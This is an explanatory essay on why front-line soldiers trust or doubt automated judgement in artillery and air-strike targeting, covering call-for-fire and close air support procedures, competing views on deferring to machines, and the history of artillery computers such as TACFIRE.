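# Why front-line soldiers trust or doubt automated judgement in combat

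## How soldiers call for fire and where machines come in

Fire support is artillery, mortar, rocket, naval or air attack that helps troops on the ground. The soldiers who need it can often see the enemy or know roughly where the shooting comes from. The gun crews are kilometres away and cannot see the target, and a pilot may see only a rooftop among other rooftops. The crews and pilots therefore have to rely on the soldiers' description of where the target is. A mistake along the way can put the shell or bomb on civilians or on the attacker's own side. Soldiers call hitting their own side friendly fire or fratricide.

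Armies have used machines to help direct fire since the first artillery computers. Some machines compute how to aim a gun, others detect or identify possible targets, and newer software proposes what to attack. People with combat responsibilities have responded to them with anything from enthusiasm to contempt. Following one mission by gun and one by aircraft makes it easier to see what these people are asked to believe in each case.

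### An artillery mission

The American procedure follows NATO agreements, so allied armies work in much the same way. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Call for Indirect Fire*, a handout for new officers, calls the forward observer the "eyes" of the system, the fire direction centre its "brain" and the firing unit its "muscle".

The forward observer, the soldier who sees the target and asks for fire on it, first works out where he is himself, then the direction and distance to the target. Both measurements carry error. Artillery measures angles in mils, 6,400 to the circle, because one mil spans about one metre at a distance of 1,000 metres:

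sideways distance in metres = (range in metres ÷ 1,000) × angle in mils

The hand compass that Marine officers use is accurate to within 50 mils, so at 2,000 metres the bearing alone can put the target 100 metres to one side. Distance is harder to judge, and the handout's aids include counting football fields and noticing whether the branches of a tree are visible. In the U.S. Army's *FM 6-30*, an older manual for observers, the average error with map, compass and binoculars is about 500 metres, no better than in the Second World War, and any comparison between a machine and a human observer has to start from that figure. Laser range finders and position-locating devices reduce the error considerably.

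The observer then radios a call for fire in three short transmissions. The first says who he is and what kind of mission he wants, the second gives the target's location, and the third describes the target and how to attack it. After each one, the fire direction centre reads the words back and he corrects any mistakes. He decides what to ask for, but the call is "a request, not an order". His company's fire support officer listens to every call, partly to prevent friendly fire. That officer can let an observer contact any available guns directly, limit him to one unit, or require each request to go through company headquarters. The choice depends partly on how well trained the officer thinks the observer is, so trust between soldiers already shaped the radio procedure before they were asked to trust software.

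A fire direction centre does two jobs. Tactical fire direction means deciding whether and in what order to attack targets, with which weapon and how much ammunition. Technical fire direction means computing how to aim a gun so that its shell lands on a given point. A fire direction officer supervises both, according to *FM 6-50*, a US manual for artillery batteries. In a worked example for an anti-armour shell in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery*, the officer issues the fire order, one soldier plots the target on a chart and measures range and direction, and another corrects for the difference in height. A third, whose job title is "computer", turns all this into settings for the gun. The crew announce each fire command aloud as they determine it. On training ranges, two certified people should each work out the safety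 limits independently.

The centre next tells the observer which unit it has chosen, how many rounds that unit will fire, and any changes to his request. He repeats this word for word. The total can be large, since four rounds from each gun of an 18-gun battalion make 72 shells. By default the crews fire when ready, but if the observer has said "at my command", they wait for his order. If the expected impact is within 600 metres of friendly troops, he adds "danger close", and the centre takes extra precautions.

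Usually one gun fires first, and the observer corrects from what he sees. In the Marines' example, the target is 2,600 metres away and the first shell lands too far. The observer calls for 400 metres less, then 200 more, then 100 less, then 50 more with every gun firing. Close to his own troops, he moves the bursts in steps of 100 metres or less. These adjusting rounds are the plainest check in the procedure because they show where the shells land. They also take time and sacrifice surprise, so the U.S. Army urges observers to be accurate enough to skip them. Better instruments make that possible, but without adjusting rounds, an unnoticed error may not appear until all the guns fire.

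Urgent calls skip other checks. When troops are already under fire, the observer can ask for immediate suppression in a single transmission, and the centre sends no message about its decisions. In the Marines' printed example of such a call, the observer sends grid 221 432 and the centre answers with 220 432, a point 100 metres to the west. The difference is presumably a misprint, but a read-back is meant to catch this kind of error.

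### An air strike

Aircraft attacking near friendly troops come under tighter control. *Counterland*, the U.S. Air Force's doctrine on air attack against land forces, requires close air support to be coordinated in detail with the troops' own fire and movement, and controlled in real time to prevent friendly fire. An air controller, formally a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), exercises that control and is certified to direct and clear air strikes. Under *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), the NATO standard, a forward observer does not qualify as a controller but may give one information about the target.

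Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), the ground commander whom the aircraft are supporting answers for all ordnance and delegates the power to release weapons to the controller for a particular engagement. The controller sends the pilot a nine-line brief, which includes the target's height, description and location and the distance to the nearest friendly troops. The aircrew check that the location is where they would expect the target to be, then read back the height, the location and any restrictions. The controller and crew keep talking until the controller is satisfied that they mean the same target. The pilot reports when he turns in to attack, and the controller answers "cleared hot", "continue dry" (carry on, but release nothing) or "abort".

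How much the controller has to see for himself varies:

- Under Type 1 control he watches both the target and the aircraft and judges from its flight path where the weapon will go.
- Under Type 2 he still clears each attack, but may work from another observer's or a sensor's information.
- Under Type 3 he clears several attacks at once, within limits he has set.

He can call an abort under all three. Once the weapon has been released, an abort can do little, because the flight usually lasts less than 30 seconds and only some weapons can change course.

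The Joint Chiefs of Staff list "lack of confidence in a particular platform" among the reasons for choosing visual (Type 1) control, and a U.S. Marine Corps handout for controllers uses the same phrase. Official procedure therefore leaves room for a controller who doubts a machine. But watching the aircraft doesn't show the controller where a satellite-guided bomb will go, because the bomb steers for the coordinates in its memory whichever way the aircraft is pointing. The Joint Chiefs therefore advise against Type 1 control for such weapons. When the plan is to bomb a set of coordinates, the aircrew read them back from the weapon or the aircraft's own system, so that the controller hears the coordinates the bomb will use.

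Somebody also has to accept the remaining risk. *Joint Close Air Support* (Balding, 2011), a briefing for American weapon developers, sets the threshold at a 0.1 per cent chance of incapacitating a friendly soldier. If friendly soldiers are closer to the target than the distance that carries this risk, the ground commander must take responsibility. One slide describes a member of an air control party crouching behind a tank turret 125 metres from the building under attack, when the 0.1 per cent distance for that bomb was 185 metres. No computer in the system decides whether to accept that risk, and legal responsibility for the decision is a separate matter.

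### Four things people mean by "the machine knows better"

Someone who tells a soldier that a machine knows better may be making any of four claims. They call for different evidence.

The machine may *calculate* better. TACFIRE, the US Army's first large artillery command computer system, and its successor AFATDS take over arithmetic that crews once did on charts. *Delivery of Fires*, an American guide to artillery battalions, describes the same process whether it is done by hand or by TACFIRE. The claim of better calculation is the easiest to test, because a calculation has a right answer that a second crew can work out separately. But the guide also counts tactical fire direction as part of the automated process, so a gunner who accepted the aiming data could still object to the choice of target or ammunition.

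A machine may *see or identify* targets better than a person. A laser spot tracker on an aircraft looks for laser light that troops on the ground bounce off a target. It can find a target the pilot would miss, but it can also lock on to smoke, dust or the laser device itself, which friendly soldiers are holding. The Joint Chiefs forbid aircrew to rely on the tracker alone to identify a target. Newer systems, such as the American Maven, use computer vision to find and identify targets.

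A machine may *recommend* better than a person does. A decision-support system is software that recommends an identification, target or action for a person to accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Israel's Gospel and Lavender and Ukraine's GIS Arta as examples from current wars. There may be no single right answer to compare a recommendation with, because a recommendation to strike depends on how much certainty is required, and commanders set that threshold.

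A machine may also decide better. Once the crew of an American warship have put its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, the gun tracks an incoming missile and fires without a further order. The crew decide whether to switch that mode on and, if there is time, whether to stop the gun. Decisions are usually handed over to machines for speed, which also makes the machines hard to supervise.

A soldier can accept one of these claims and refuse the next, and can use some of the devices in a rucksack but not others. Balding reported that air controllers in Afghanistan called their digital messaging kits "heavy expensive paperweights/doorstops" and often left them at base. They made an exception for ROVER, a receiver that showed them the video from an aircraft's camera. One controller took the laser range finder and left the rest. They complained about the weight, the cables and the setup time. Nobody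 in the briefing said the kits gave wrong answers, so not every abandoned device should be counted as a case of distrust.

### Confidence, trust and reliance

Everyday speech uses "trust" for several things that can come apart in combat. The terms below keep them separate.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The belief that a machine can do the job | A gunner expects the computer's aiming data to be right |
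| Trust | The willingness to depend on a machine when one's own or others' lives are at stake | A platoon leader agrees to fire on that data 300 metres from his own soldiers |
| Reliance | What a person does: following or overriding the machine, whatever he or she says about it | The crew send the data to the guns, or work it out again by hand |
| Automation bias, error of commission | Following a machine when it is wrong | A controller passes on a coordinate that his own map contradicts |
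| Automation bias, error of omission | Failing to act because the machine gave no warning | A crew overlook a hazard because no alert appeared |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting a machine's advice although it is better than the alternative | An observer prefers his guess at the distance to an accurate range finder |
| Calibrated trust | Trust that matches how reliable the machine is in the conditions at hand | A crew use the computer freely with fresh weather data and check it when the data are old |

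Kahn and colleagues treat automation bias and algorithm aversion as distinct, rather than as opposite ends of one scale. A person who follows a machine too readily is unlikely to be averse to it, but a person free of automation bias need not be averse either. That holds for one machine doing one task. Across the four claims, the same officer could easily show both faults, accepting the computer's arithmetic without checking it and dismissing a correct identification. Their military example of aversion is the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

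Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, borrows a distinction between two kinds of trust from the researchers Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. *Performance trust* is the belief that someone or something is capable and reliable. *Moral trust* is the belief that they are sincere and ethical. People judge each other on both, but judge machines mostly on performance. Wood's example is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that dependably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them, but never takes into account whether civilians are nearby. An officer might be right not to trust this system, even though it is capable and reliable. A system that strikes less often because its designers built in restraint could deserve more trust. Trust also depends on the mission. Wood supposes that peacekeepers might distrust the same lethal drone that a regular unit fighting a comparable army would value.

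When a soldier says "I don't trust that thing", accuracy figures may not address his concern. He may believe the figures and still want a person in the loop who cares whether the platoon on the ridge is his own. With a machine, he has to place that kind of trust largely in the people who designed it and chose its limits, and he has usually never met them.

An air controller who has told everyone that he distrusts his targeting tablet may still rely on it when his platoon is under fire at night. If it gives him a coordinate for the enemy machine gun and he has no time to compare it with a map, he may simply pass it to the pilot. The tablet's log would then show complete reliance, even though he would have reported low trust on a questionnaire the day before. He would have depended on the machine with lives at stake, but hardly willingly, because he had no better option.

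If the coordinate turns out to be wrong, he has made an error of commission by the definition in the table, but it is less clear that he judged badly. If the alternative was a hurried estimate with an error of several hundred metres, following the tablet may have been the better bet despite the bad result. He could still rely on the pilot to look at the location and ask if it seemed odd. Performance trust in the pilot's eyes and moral trust in the pilot's willingness to speak up may have made the doubtful tablet tolerable.

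Researchers can invent cases like this one much more easily than they can observe them. Kahn and colleagues describe existing studies of militaries as limited. For their own experiment, they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 236 took part. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey, in return for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course. Other work covers serving officers, and one survey asked air controllers about drones. The evidence on gunners comes more from how crews worked with their computers than from measured attitudes. Hardly any of this work covers infantry under fire, who suffer the consequences when a shell falls short. Balding's remarks from Afghanistan come from closer to the fighting than most of the evidence, but they are only a few unsigned lines on a set of slides.

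## Three views of how far a soldier should defer to the machine

Opinions about whether a soldier should act on a machine's answer, check it or ignore it fall roughly into three groups. Some people think he should normally defer to the machine. Others think he should doubt it until he has his own grounds for believing it. A third group thinks his trust should depend on how reliable the machine is in the current conditions. Few officers hold a pure form of any of these views, and several of those quoted below give an argument for one view while holding another.

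### Defer to the machine

On 14 October 1969 General William Westmoreland, the US Army's Chief of Staff and former commander in Vietnam, described an "automated battlefield" to the Association of the U.S. Army, a group of Army supporters. Senator Barry Goldwater, who had seen some of the new devices and liked them, put the speech into the Congressional Record (1969) two days later.

Westmoreland argued from the Army's experience in Vietnam, where it had helicopters and ample firepower but often could not find the enemy. He said it was "not quite a giant without eyes", though he saw some truth in the comparison. Armies had always used many of their troops to pin an enemy in place until the guns could hit him. The Army began field experiments with new sensors in mid-1968, and the results convinced Westmoreland that commanders would need far fewer troops for that job if sensors tracked the enemy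 continuously and the guns could respond at once. He expected data links, computers and automated fire control to let the Army target enemy forces "almost instantaneously", with a first round that would almost certainly kill. He was confident that Americans would applaud whatever replaced "wherever possible the man with the machine".

He expected some people to object that the infantry was still bearing the brunt of the war, and he answered with two examples from history. The tanks of the First World War were slow, clumsy and largely ineffective, yet a few officers had foreseen that they would lead to the armoured forces of the next war. The airmobile division had likewise developed from the helicopters of the 1950s. He said the automated battlefield should be no more than ten years away.

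Westmoreland did not propose that a machine should choose what to attack. His system would help the commander to decide, and he still wanted skilled soldiers and mobile units. He was claiming that machines see and calculate better than people do. Later advocates have gone further, and in its full form the argument runs:

1. Machines find targets, compute and react faster than people can.
2. They do not tire or panic, and people in combat do both.
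3. Every dangerous job that a machine takes over spares a soldier.
4. Soldiers distrust new weapons at first, and the distrust fades with use.
5. Therefore a soldier should normally act on the machine's answer, and an army should not hold machines back because soldiers are uneasy about them.

The case for deferring to the machine is strongest when there is hardly any time to decide. In *Trust in the Machine*, US Navy commander Christi Montgomery (2019) imagines an American destroyer passing a Chinese-held reef at dusk. The captain has set the ship's Aegis system to wait for an operator's permission before it fires, which is normal in peacetime. When the alarm sounds, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away. Montgomery knew the strain between restraint and self-defence at first hand, having stood watch on the bridge of an aircraft carrier while Iranian speedboats made threatening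 runs at it. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". She thinks this policy rests on two outdated assumptions, that people will have time to judge and that they judge better than machines. However, she invented a deadline that suits her argument. An artillery mission usually allows longer than five seconds, so her case is stronger for ships and air-defence crews than for fire support.

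Testimony from Vietnam supports the third premise. A hostile article in the Oregon Daily Emerald (1972) quotes from closed Senate hearings in November 1970 on the new sensors. General Williamson told the senators about sensors around American camps that gave early warning of attack. He said he had never seen "a more confident group of cooks", who had killed some 78 attackers in one night and boasted of serving a hot breakfast on time. The sensors had an easy task there, since anyone creeping towards the wire at night was probably an enemy.

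Captain Eric Sanderson, an officer in the Air Force parties that control air strikes, and Aaron Hinton, a special-warfare veteran, make a newer proposal in Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026). Their "Artificial RTO" program would do the work of a radio operator, transcribing the air controller's conversation with the pilot and tracking friendly positions on the controller's digital map. A small language model on the controller's phone would pick out the details of the attack brief. Separate software would do the arithmetic, because language models sometimes produce false information, and a store of current rules and weapon data would supply the limits. In their example, a controller asks for a 500-pound bomb. The program detects a protected building 250 metres from the target, calculates that the bomb could damage it and suggests a 250-pound bomb instead, and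 the controller agrees.

Sanderson and Hinton propose eventually putting the program on a drone, which would find targets itself and draft the whole brief. The controller would then review the plan and clear the attack. Sanderson and Hinton report no trial of this, and a controller managing several such drones might have little time for the review.

The Pentagon's leaders have been pushing in the same direction. In January 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered a "wartime approach to blockers" in areas that included testing and evaluation, as Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry recount in the Modern War Journal. Task & Purpose reported a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief that US forces used AI in attacking 2,000 targets within 96 hours during recent fighting against Iran. That is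 evidence of speed, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones.

Advocates of military AI who accept that soldiers are wary of it often expect that wariness to fade with practice. Colonel Kenneth Jones of the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab compares AI with early aviation in Fed Gov Today's *Why the Military Won't Trust AI Until It Logs Thousands of Hours* (2026). *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends putting AI tools into command centres during real operations, partly to build a community of experienced users.

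This fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. Westmoreland chose two weapons that had succeeded, but soldiers also abandon devices, as air controllers did with their messaging kits in Afghanistan. The tanks that won armies over were also far better than those of 1917, so people who doubted the early tank may have judged it correctly. The automated battlefield was also far behind schedule. In October 2025, 46 years after Westmoreland's deadline, Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025) described artillery leaders who still hoped for AI that would tell soldiers where to aim, but who thought the technology of the day was nowhere near ready.

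*Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the usual reply that troops will learn to trust drones because engineers can build better ones. CSET adds a way to do this, by having the users in its command centres report back to the programmers. The reply is reasonable, but if trust depends on repairs, troops will not learn to trust drones through hours of use alone, and the army needs the information in their complaints.

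### Doubt the machine

The case for doubt draws on people who have had to interpret a machine's report or answer for a strike:

1. The person on the spot knows things that no sensor reports.
2. The machine risks nothing. If it is wrong, someone else dies and someone else has to answer for it.
3. It fails when conditions are worst, which is when the soldier most needs it.
4. The people who vouch for it are often the people who designed, bought or sold it.
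5. Therefore a soldier should treat its answer as one report among several, act on it only when he has grounds of his own, and keep the skills to fight without it.

Major General John R. Deane supported the first premise while presenting the sensors to senators at the 1970 hearings. According to the Oregon Daily Emerald, he conceded that the devices could not show a commander whom they had detected. If a microphone picked up voices, someone might gather from the conversation that the speakers were enemies. Otherwise the commander had to use his judgement and what he knew about the position of friendly forces. Deane said the commanders he had known would not fire "if they had doubts". His concession is credible because he had good reason to praise the sensors. His assurance about commanders is weaker evidence, because it covers only the men he knew.

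Jesse Crifasi, a retired chief warrant officer and former targeting officer for the 82nd Airborne Division's artillery, treats the second premise as a matter of responsibility. In Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, he points out that commanders must make sure each strike is necessary and proportionate, which they cannot do if a system is unable to explain why it picked a target. He calls such "black-box" systems "a liability rather than an asset".

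Crifasi relies on a study that compared eight statistical methods for targeting. The researchers rejected random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, because their answers came without a justification. They also rejected naïve Bayes, which treats each clue as independent of the rest. When an aircraft dives towards a ship, its speed, height and heading may all change together, and naïve Bayes would count that one manoeuvre as three separate pieces of evidence. Crifasi also objects that a general-purpose language model does not interpret "destroy" as a targeting officer would, to mean that the target cannot do its job for the rest of the mission. This objection applies to one generation of software, and he suggests training the model on military doctrine to fix the problem.

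Other officers also connect machines with blame. Fecteau, a lieutenant colonel and Iraq veteran, argues in *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* that AI adds to people's responsibility to use judgement and restraint. In a survey that Lieutenant Colonel Paul Lushenko described for the Modern War Institute, an unnamed officer wanted strike systems "without a human to hold accountable" to be more than 95 per cent accurate, which means fewer than one wrong target in twenty.

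On the third premise, Colonel Dean Korsak, who pressed his superiors to investigate a deadly American air strike in Syria in 2019, cites the landmine. He told Task & Purpose that once a landmine is in place, it "cannot distinguish friend from foe" and is difficult to recall. He grants that modern systems are far more sophisticated, and asks for good data, thorough validation and human oversight.

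Major Jerry Hudson described more ordinary failures in 1970. When an investigator asked him whether false alarms had caused much trouble, he said they had, later on. He added that the term "false alarm" had been replaced by "non targetable activation".

Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an essay by a participant in Pentagon war games, takes the third premise furthest. After a cyberattack, technicians at a safe base can repair the software and restore the data, but a ship or platoon that is under fire at the same time may not survive long enough to do so. The essay therefore recommends that armies keep older stand-alone equipment and continue to teach soldiers to navigate, communicate and fight without computers. This is a forecast based on war games and reasoning, so it is weaker evidence than a combat record would be.

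Hudson's new vocabulary also bears on the fourth premise, because a soldier who reads reports written in it will struggle to learn how often the sensors are wrong. Sellers were close to the project from the start. Westmoreland praised his audience in 1969 for its "military-industrial-labor-academic-scientific cooperation", and three months later more than 800 contractors attended a briefing on the automated battlefield, according to the Oregon Daily Emerald. Dakota Digital Academy blames groupthink among military leaders and the momentum of the buying system. It quotes an Air Force research official who complained that neither program offices nor contractors had a clear view of the electronics they were delivering, and who asked, "How can I possibly trust it?" A seller's interest is a good reason to check his figures, but it does not make them false. Crifasi himself now advises the defence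 industry.

These officers' testimony supports the argument's premises better than its conclusion, since none of them called for doing without machines. Deane was presenting the sensors to the people who paid for them, Crifasi wants AI at every stage of targeting, and Korsak asks for safeguards.

Montgomery's argument directly challenges the first premise. The person on the spot may know more than the sensor and still get it wrong, and she expects human judgement to fail more often when the situation is ambiguous and time is short. The 500-metre average error of observers without laser range finders also counts against the premise.

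The doubters' best reply is that a corrupted program could reach every drone or tablet on a network at once. When Afghan soldiers turned their weapons on the Americans beside them, an example Dakota Digital Academy gives, each attack did damage in only one place.

Suppose that each of 100 observers makes a serious mistake on 5 per cent of days, independently of the others. On an average day about five of them are wrong, and the other 95 can carry on. If all 100 instead rely on the same program, which fails for everyone at once on 2 per cent of days, the average falls to two mistakes a day. The program is more accurate, but on one day in fifty all 100 observers are wrong together, and an enemy who caused the failure would attack that day. An army could sensibly prefer the observers' own judgement, or at least insist that they stay in practice.

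### Match trust to reliability

The third view takes something from each of the other two:

1. A machine is more reliable than a soldier in some conditions and less reliable in others.
2. Following it where it is worse gets people killed, and so does ignoring it where it is better.
3. Training, testing and design can teach users to tell these conditions apart in time to act.
4. Therefore a soldier's trust should follow the machine's reliability in the conditions at hand, and the army owes him the means to judge it.

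Air defence provides examples of both too much trust in automation and too little. The psychologist John Hawley found that uncritical trust led Patriot missile crews to attack friendly aircraft in 2003, while Kahn and colleagues blame the crew of the *Vincennes* for dismissing a correct identification.

A hypothetical example shows what matching could gain. A system identifies vehicles correctly 98 per cent of the time in clear air and 60 per cent in smoke, while a soldier manages 85 per cent in both. The table gives the share of correct identifications under three rules.

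| Rule | 90% clear air, 10% smoke | Half clear air, half smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the machine | 94.2% | 79% |
| Always follow the soldier | 85% | 85% |
| Follow the machine in clear air and the soldier in smoke | 96.7% | 91.5% |

On a test range with mostly clear air, always deferring to the machine looks nearly as good as matching deference to the conditions, but in a smoky battle it is worse than ignoring the machine. The crew couldn't see this from a single accuracy figure measured on the range, so people who hold the third view want tests in smoke, under jamming and with broken links, and want soldiers to see the results for each condition.

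Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, expects most future American operations to take place where connections are poor or absent. He separates the task of buying AI for such places from that of building soldiers' trust in it and their ability to use it responsibly. Edwards, whose thesis appears in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, wants aircrew to study the limits of their systems, keep checking the AI's logic and step in when it behaves oddly. He also wants them to train alongside military lawyers.

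Adam Ropelewski, writing in the Modern War Journal, sees dangers beyond wrong targets in relying too much on automated recommendations. American doctrine expects junior leaders to act on their commander's intent when orders are late or incomplete, and he fears that leaders who rely on algorithms will lose this habit. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin is more enthusiastic about AI and credits the planning program CamoGPT with showing staffs what they have overlooked, but says further progress depends partly on how leaders cultivate trust and disciplined judgement.

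Design can also help. Sanderson and Hinton divide the work between a language model, which interprets speech, and ordinary software, which does the arithmetic, so that each handles what it does reliably. A controller could then learn to watch for misheard words and worry less about the arithmetic.

In *From Reliability to Fit*, C. Anthony Pfaff (2026) argues that armies should care less about how reliable a model is and more about how well people and machine work together under uncertainty. An accurate program could still make a team worse, for example if its answers came too late or in a form that a tired controller misread.

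Supporters of the third view can accept much of this. They can measure how often crew and machine together hit the right target, rather than testing the machine alone. Daniels also recommends learning from companies that feed users' comments into the next update.

But a soldier who has learned where one version fails may be wrong about the next, and an order to field new models within 30 days gives him little time to find out. Deliberate deception is even harder to allow for because, unlike smoke, tampering with the data on his screen may leave no sign he can see. The third premise will therefore hold only for some machines and some training.

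### Four questions that divide the views

Soldiers whose doubt is based on real failures will check the functions that go wrong and leave the others alone, while those who doubt out of habit or pride will distrust good and bad functions alike. A survey that asks only whether soldiers trust "AI" cannot separate the two, because it lumps all the functions together. Comparing records of what crews checked with records of what failed would provide much better evidence.

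The three views also differ on how experience affects trust. Advocates of deference expect trust to grow with use, while doubters expect use to reveal more faults. On the third view, soldiers should come to trust the machine more or less depending on how well it performs. Experience may also lead soldiers to trust it too much. Major Justin Gates, in another of the theses that Air University summarises, lists pilots' complacency and fading manual skills among the severe risks of automation. The clearest test would follow the same soldiers over time as they use the same version of a machine. Comparing users with non-users would be easier, but the results would be harder to interpret because soldiers who were already enthusiastic may have volunteered to use the machine.

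People also disagree about whether pressure produces too much reliance or too little. A controller under fire may pass on a coordinate because he has no time to check it, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* relied on their system too little. The machine's settings may explain part of the difference. A crew who freeze have in effect relied completely on a weapon that fires unless someone stops it, but not at all on one that needs permission to fire, as the Aegis system did in Montgomery's story. An experiment that used only one of these settings could easily mislead.

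The last question is whether a commander can keep responsibility while handing over judgement. Much depends on which judgement he hands over. Suppose that Montgomery's captain sees an unidentified object closing on the ship, and let p be the chance that it is an enemy missile. Firing is the better choice when

p × (loss from not firing at a missile) > (1 − p) × (loss from firing at something harmless)

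If the two losses are equal, the captain should fire once p passes 50 per cent. If a mistaken shot would be nine times as bad, perhaps because it could start a war with China, he should hold fire until p passes 90 per cent. A machine may well estimate p faster and more accurately than he can. The losses depend on values and policy, and he or his superiors could set them beforehand and answer for them.

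Someone who favours deference may find that enough. Montgomery also requires that people be able to predict what the machine will do and trace how it decided. Crifasi's argument about black boxes implies that a captain who cannot see the reasons for an estimate cannot properly answer for the shot. A supporter of the third view might say that he can if he knows the machine's record in similar conditions, just as he answers for a lookout without seeing what the lookout sees. But there would probably be no such record for a new enemy missile in the first hours of a war.

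## Why artillery crews kept checking the computer

Among ground troops, gunners have the longest record of taking aiming data from a computer. The US Army began fielding a system called TACFIRE in the late 1970s, later replaced it with IFSAS, and began replacing IFSAS with AFATDS in 1997. Throughout that time, gunners complained about the computers in their professional journals, so their doubts can be compared with what went wrong. Most complaints were about breakdowns, the training the system required, and how the software ranked targets and chose weapons. Few gunners disputed its arithmetic. They still had good reason to check the aiming data, because even a correct calculation will send a shell to the wrong place if someone enters a wrong height or an old weather report.

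### Working out the aim by hand

A crew working by hand starts by marking the guns and the target on a gridded chart. *Last line of defense* (Gaylord, 2011) describes Private Bronson Koeber doing this in a small shelter on the back of a Humvee, during an exercise in Washington State. Using a pin and an L-shaped steel ruler, he could tell his section in less than a minute where the gun should fire. He had to plot to within 30 metres, and the shaft of the pin alone covered that distance on the chart.

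The chart gives range and direction. Those would be enough if the guns and the target stood at the same height, in standard weather, and every barrel performed as the tables assume. Since they never quite do, the crew make corrections:

1. For height, they read the target's altitude from a map and subtract the guns'. If the target is 120 metres higher and 6,000 metres away, the barrel must point about 20 mils higher (120 ÷ 6), plus a small allowance for the curve of the shell's path.
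2. For weather, they use a report on wind, air temperature and air density, which other soldiers measure with a balloon. The report goes out of date as the weather changes.
3. For muzzle velocity, the speed at which the shell leaves the barrel, they allow for wear in each gun and for differences between batches of propellant. In a vacuum, range would rise with the square of this speed, so a gun firing 1 per cent slow would drop its shells 2 per cent short, or 200 metres at a range of 10 kilometres. Air resistance makes the real effect smaller, but it still matters near friendly troops.
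4. They then look up the corrected range in a firing table, a book that lists the barrel's elevation for each range, type of shell and amount of propellant. They add the correction for height and pass the result to the guns.

A gunnery computer stores the guns' positions, their muzzle velocities and the latest weather report, calculates the shell's flight in small steps, and displays the settings for the gun. It does not misread a line in a table, as a person might. But people still have to supply the target's location and height, keep the stored data current, and load the right amount of propellant. An overcharged round goes astray even if the aiming data are good. Crawley (2009) reports in *Reunion gives some Soldiers closure* that one such round killed four people at Fort Sill in 1989.

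Height is an easy thing to get wrong. Suppose a crew enter the target's altitude as 200 metres lower than it really is, and the shell comes down at an angle of 30 degrees. The computer correctly finds a path that ends 200 metres underneath the target, so the shell hits the ground before it gets there. If the ground around the target is level, the shell falls short by

200 m ÷ tan 30° ≈ 346 m

The error shrinks to about 115 metres if the shells fall at a steeper angle of 60 degrees, and grows to nearly 750 metres at a shallow angle of 15 degrees. Shells that fall short are particularly dangerous to friendly troops, who are often on the side of the target nearest the guns.

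If a second crew repeats the calculation with the same wrong altitude, they will get the same wrong answer, and the agreement will make everyone more confident in it. To catch the error, they have to read the altitude off the map themselves, so a useful check covers the computer's inputs as well as its output.

In March 2002, two howitzer shells landed about a mile and a half (2.4 kilometres) short during an exercise at Fort Drum, New York, near a tent where soldiers were eating breakfast. AccessWDUN's *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent* reported the deaths while the Army was still investigating. To cause such a miss, an altitude error would have to be about 1,400 metres if the shells came down at 30 degrees, but only 210 metres if they came down at 5 degrees. Neither the distance nor that early report shows what part, if any, a computer played, so the accident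 is poor evidence for or against crews who doubted the software.

### What TACFIRE promised and what crews got

In 1971 some gunners already used FADAC, an earlier artillery computer, but much of the work was still manual. Captain William Beverley's *TACFIRE* described that year what the Army expected from the new system. An observer would enter his request in a portable device, which would send it in coded form over his ordinary radio. The computer would choose the guns and calculate the aim. A fire direction officer would review the result, and an operator would then press a switch to send it to a printer at the battery.

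Beverley expected the printed commands to reach the battery less than ten seconds after the observer's call, which would leave the officer a few seconds at most to decide whether the computer was right. He also expected a division's computer to plan in 15 minutes how 30 firing units should attack 150 targets, a job that took several hours by hand. He expected crews to find and replace a failed circuit card in under ten minutes, and units to have the system by the mid-1970s.

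The Army was still testing TACFIRE near the end of the 1970s. For *TACFIRE 01056 Human Factors Evaluation*, Griffith (1979) gave questionnaires to the soldiers in one of these field tests and interviewed some of them. The soldiers did not generally reject the system. All 27 people who rated the main control console found it acceptable. Of the staff who used a larger terminal to exchange messages with the computer, 79 per cent thought it better than voice radio. Observers were less enthusiastic about their portable device, though 58 per cent still preferred it to the radio for sending messages.

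Most of the anger was about the truck-mounted shelter that housed a battalion's computer. Sixty-two per cent of the people who worked in it called the workspace unacceptable. The noise exceeded the military limit, and fewer than half found it easy to understand each other. Several fell ill, apparently because the air conditioner could draw in carbon monoxide.

The cramped layout also made the computer harder to check, because the fire direction officer had trouble seeing the operator's screens. He could put what Griffith called "complete faith" in the operator, or he could read the printouts, but the screen sometimes lagged several minutes behind the printer, which caused confusion. He could not have given each command the quick review that Beverley had imagined, whatever he thought of the machine.

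Some soldiers also went back to voice radio for practical reasons. Typing in a moving vehicle was difficult, so observers on the move usually preferred to talk. Staff planning future missions complained about long waits for the computer's replies, and one estimated that they had to start planning two or three hours early to be sure of finishing on time.

The operators said their tasks were easy on average, but they thought they would forget how to do them without constant practice. Those who worked with the central computer estimated that they needed about two days of training a week, while observers estimated that they needed about one. One respondent wanted messages that would "make me think instead of just automatically knowing what to do". He was probably asking for harder exercises, but he had also noticed that the routine work required little thought.

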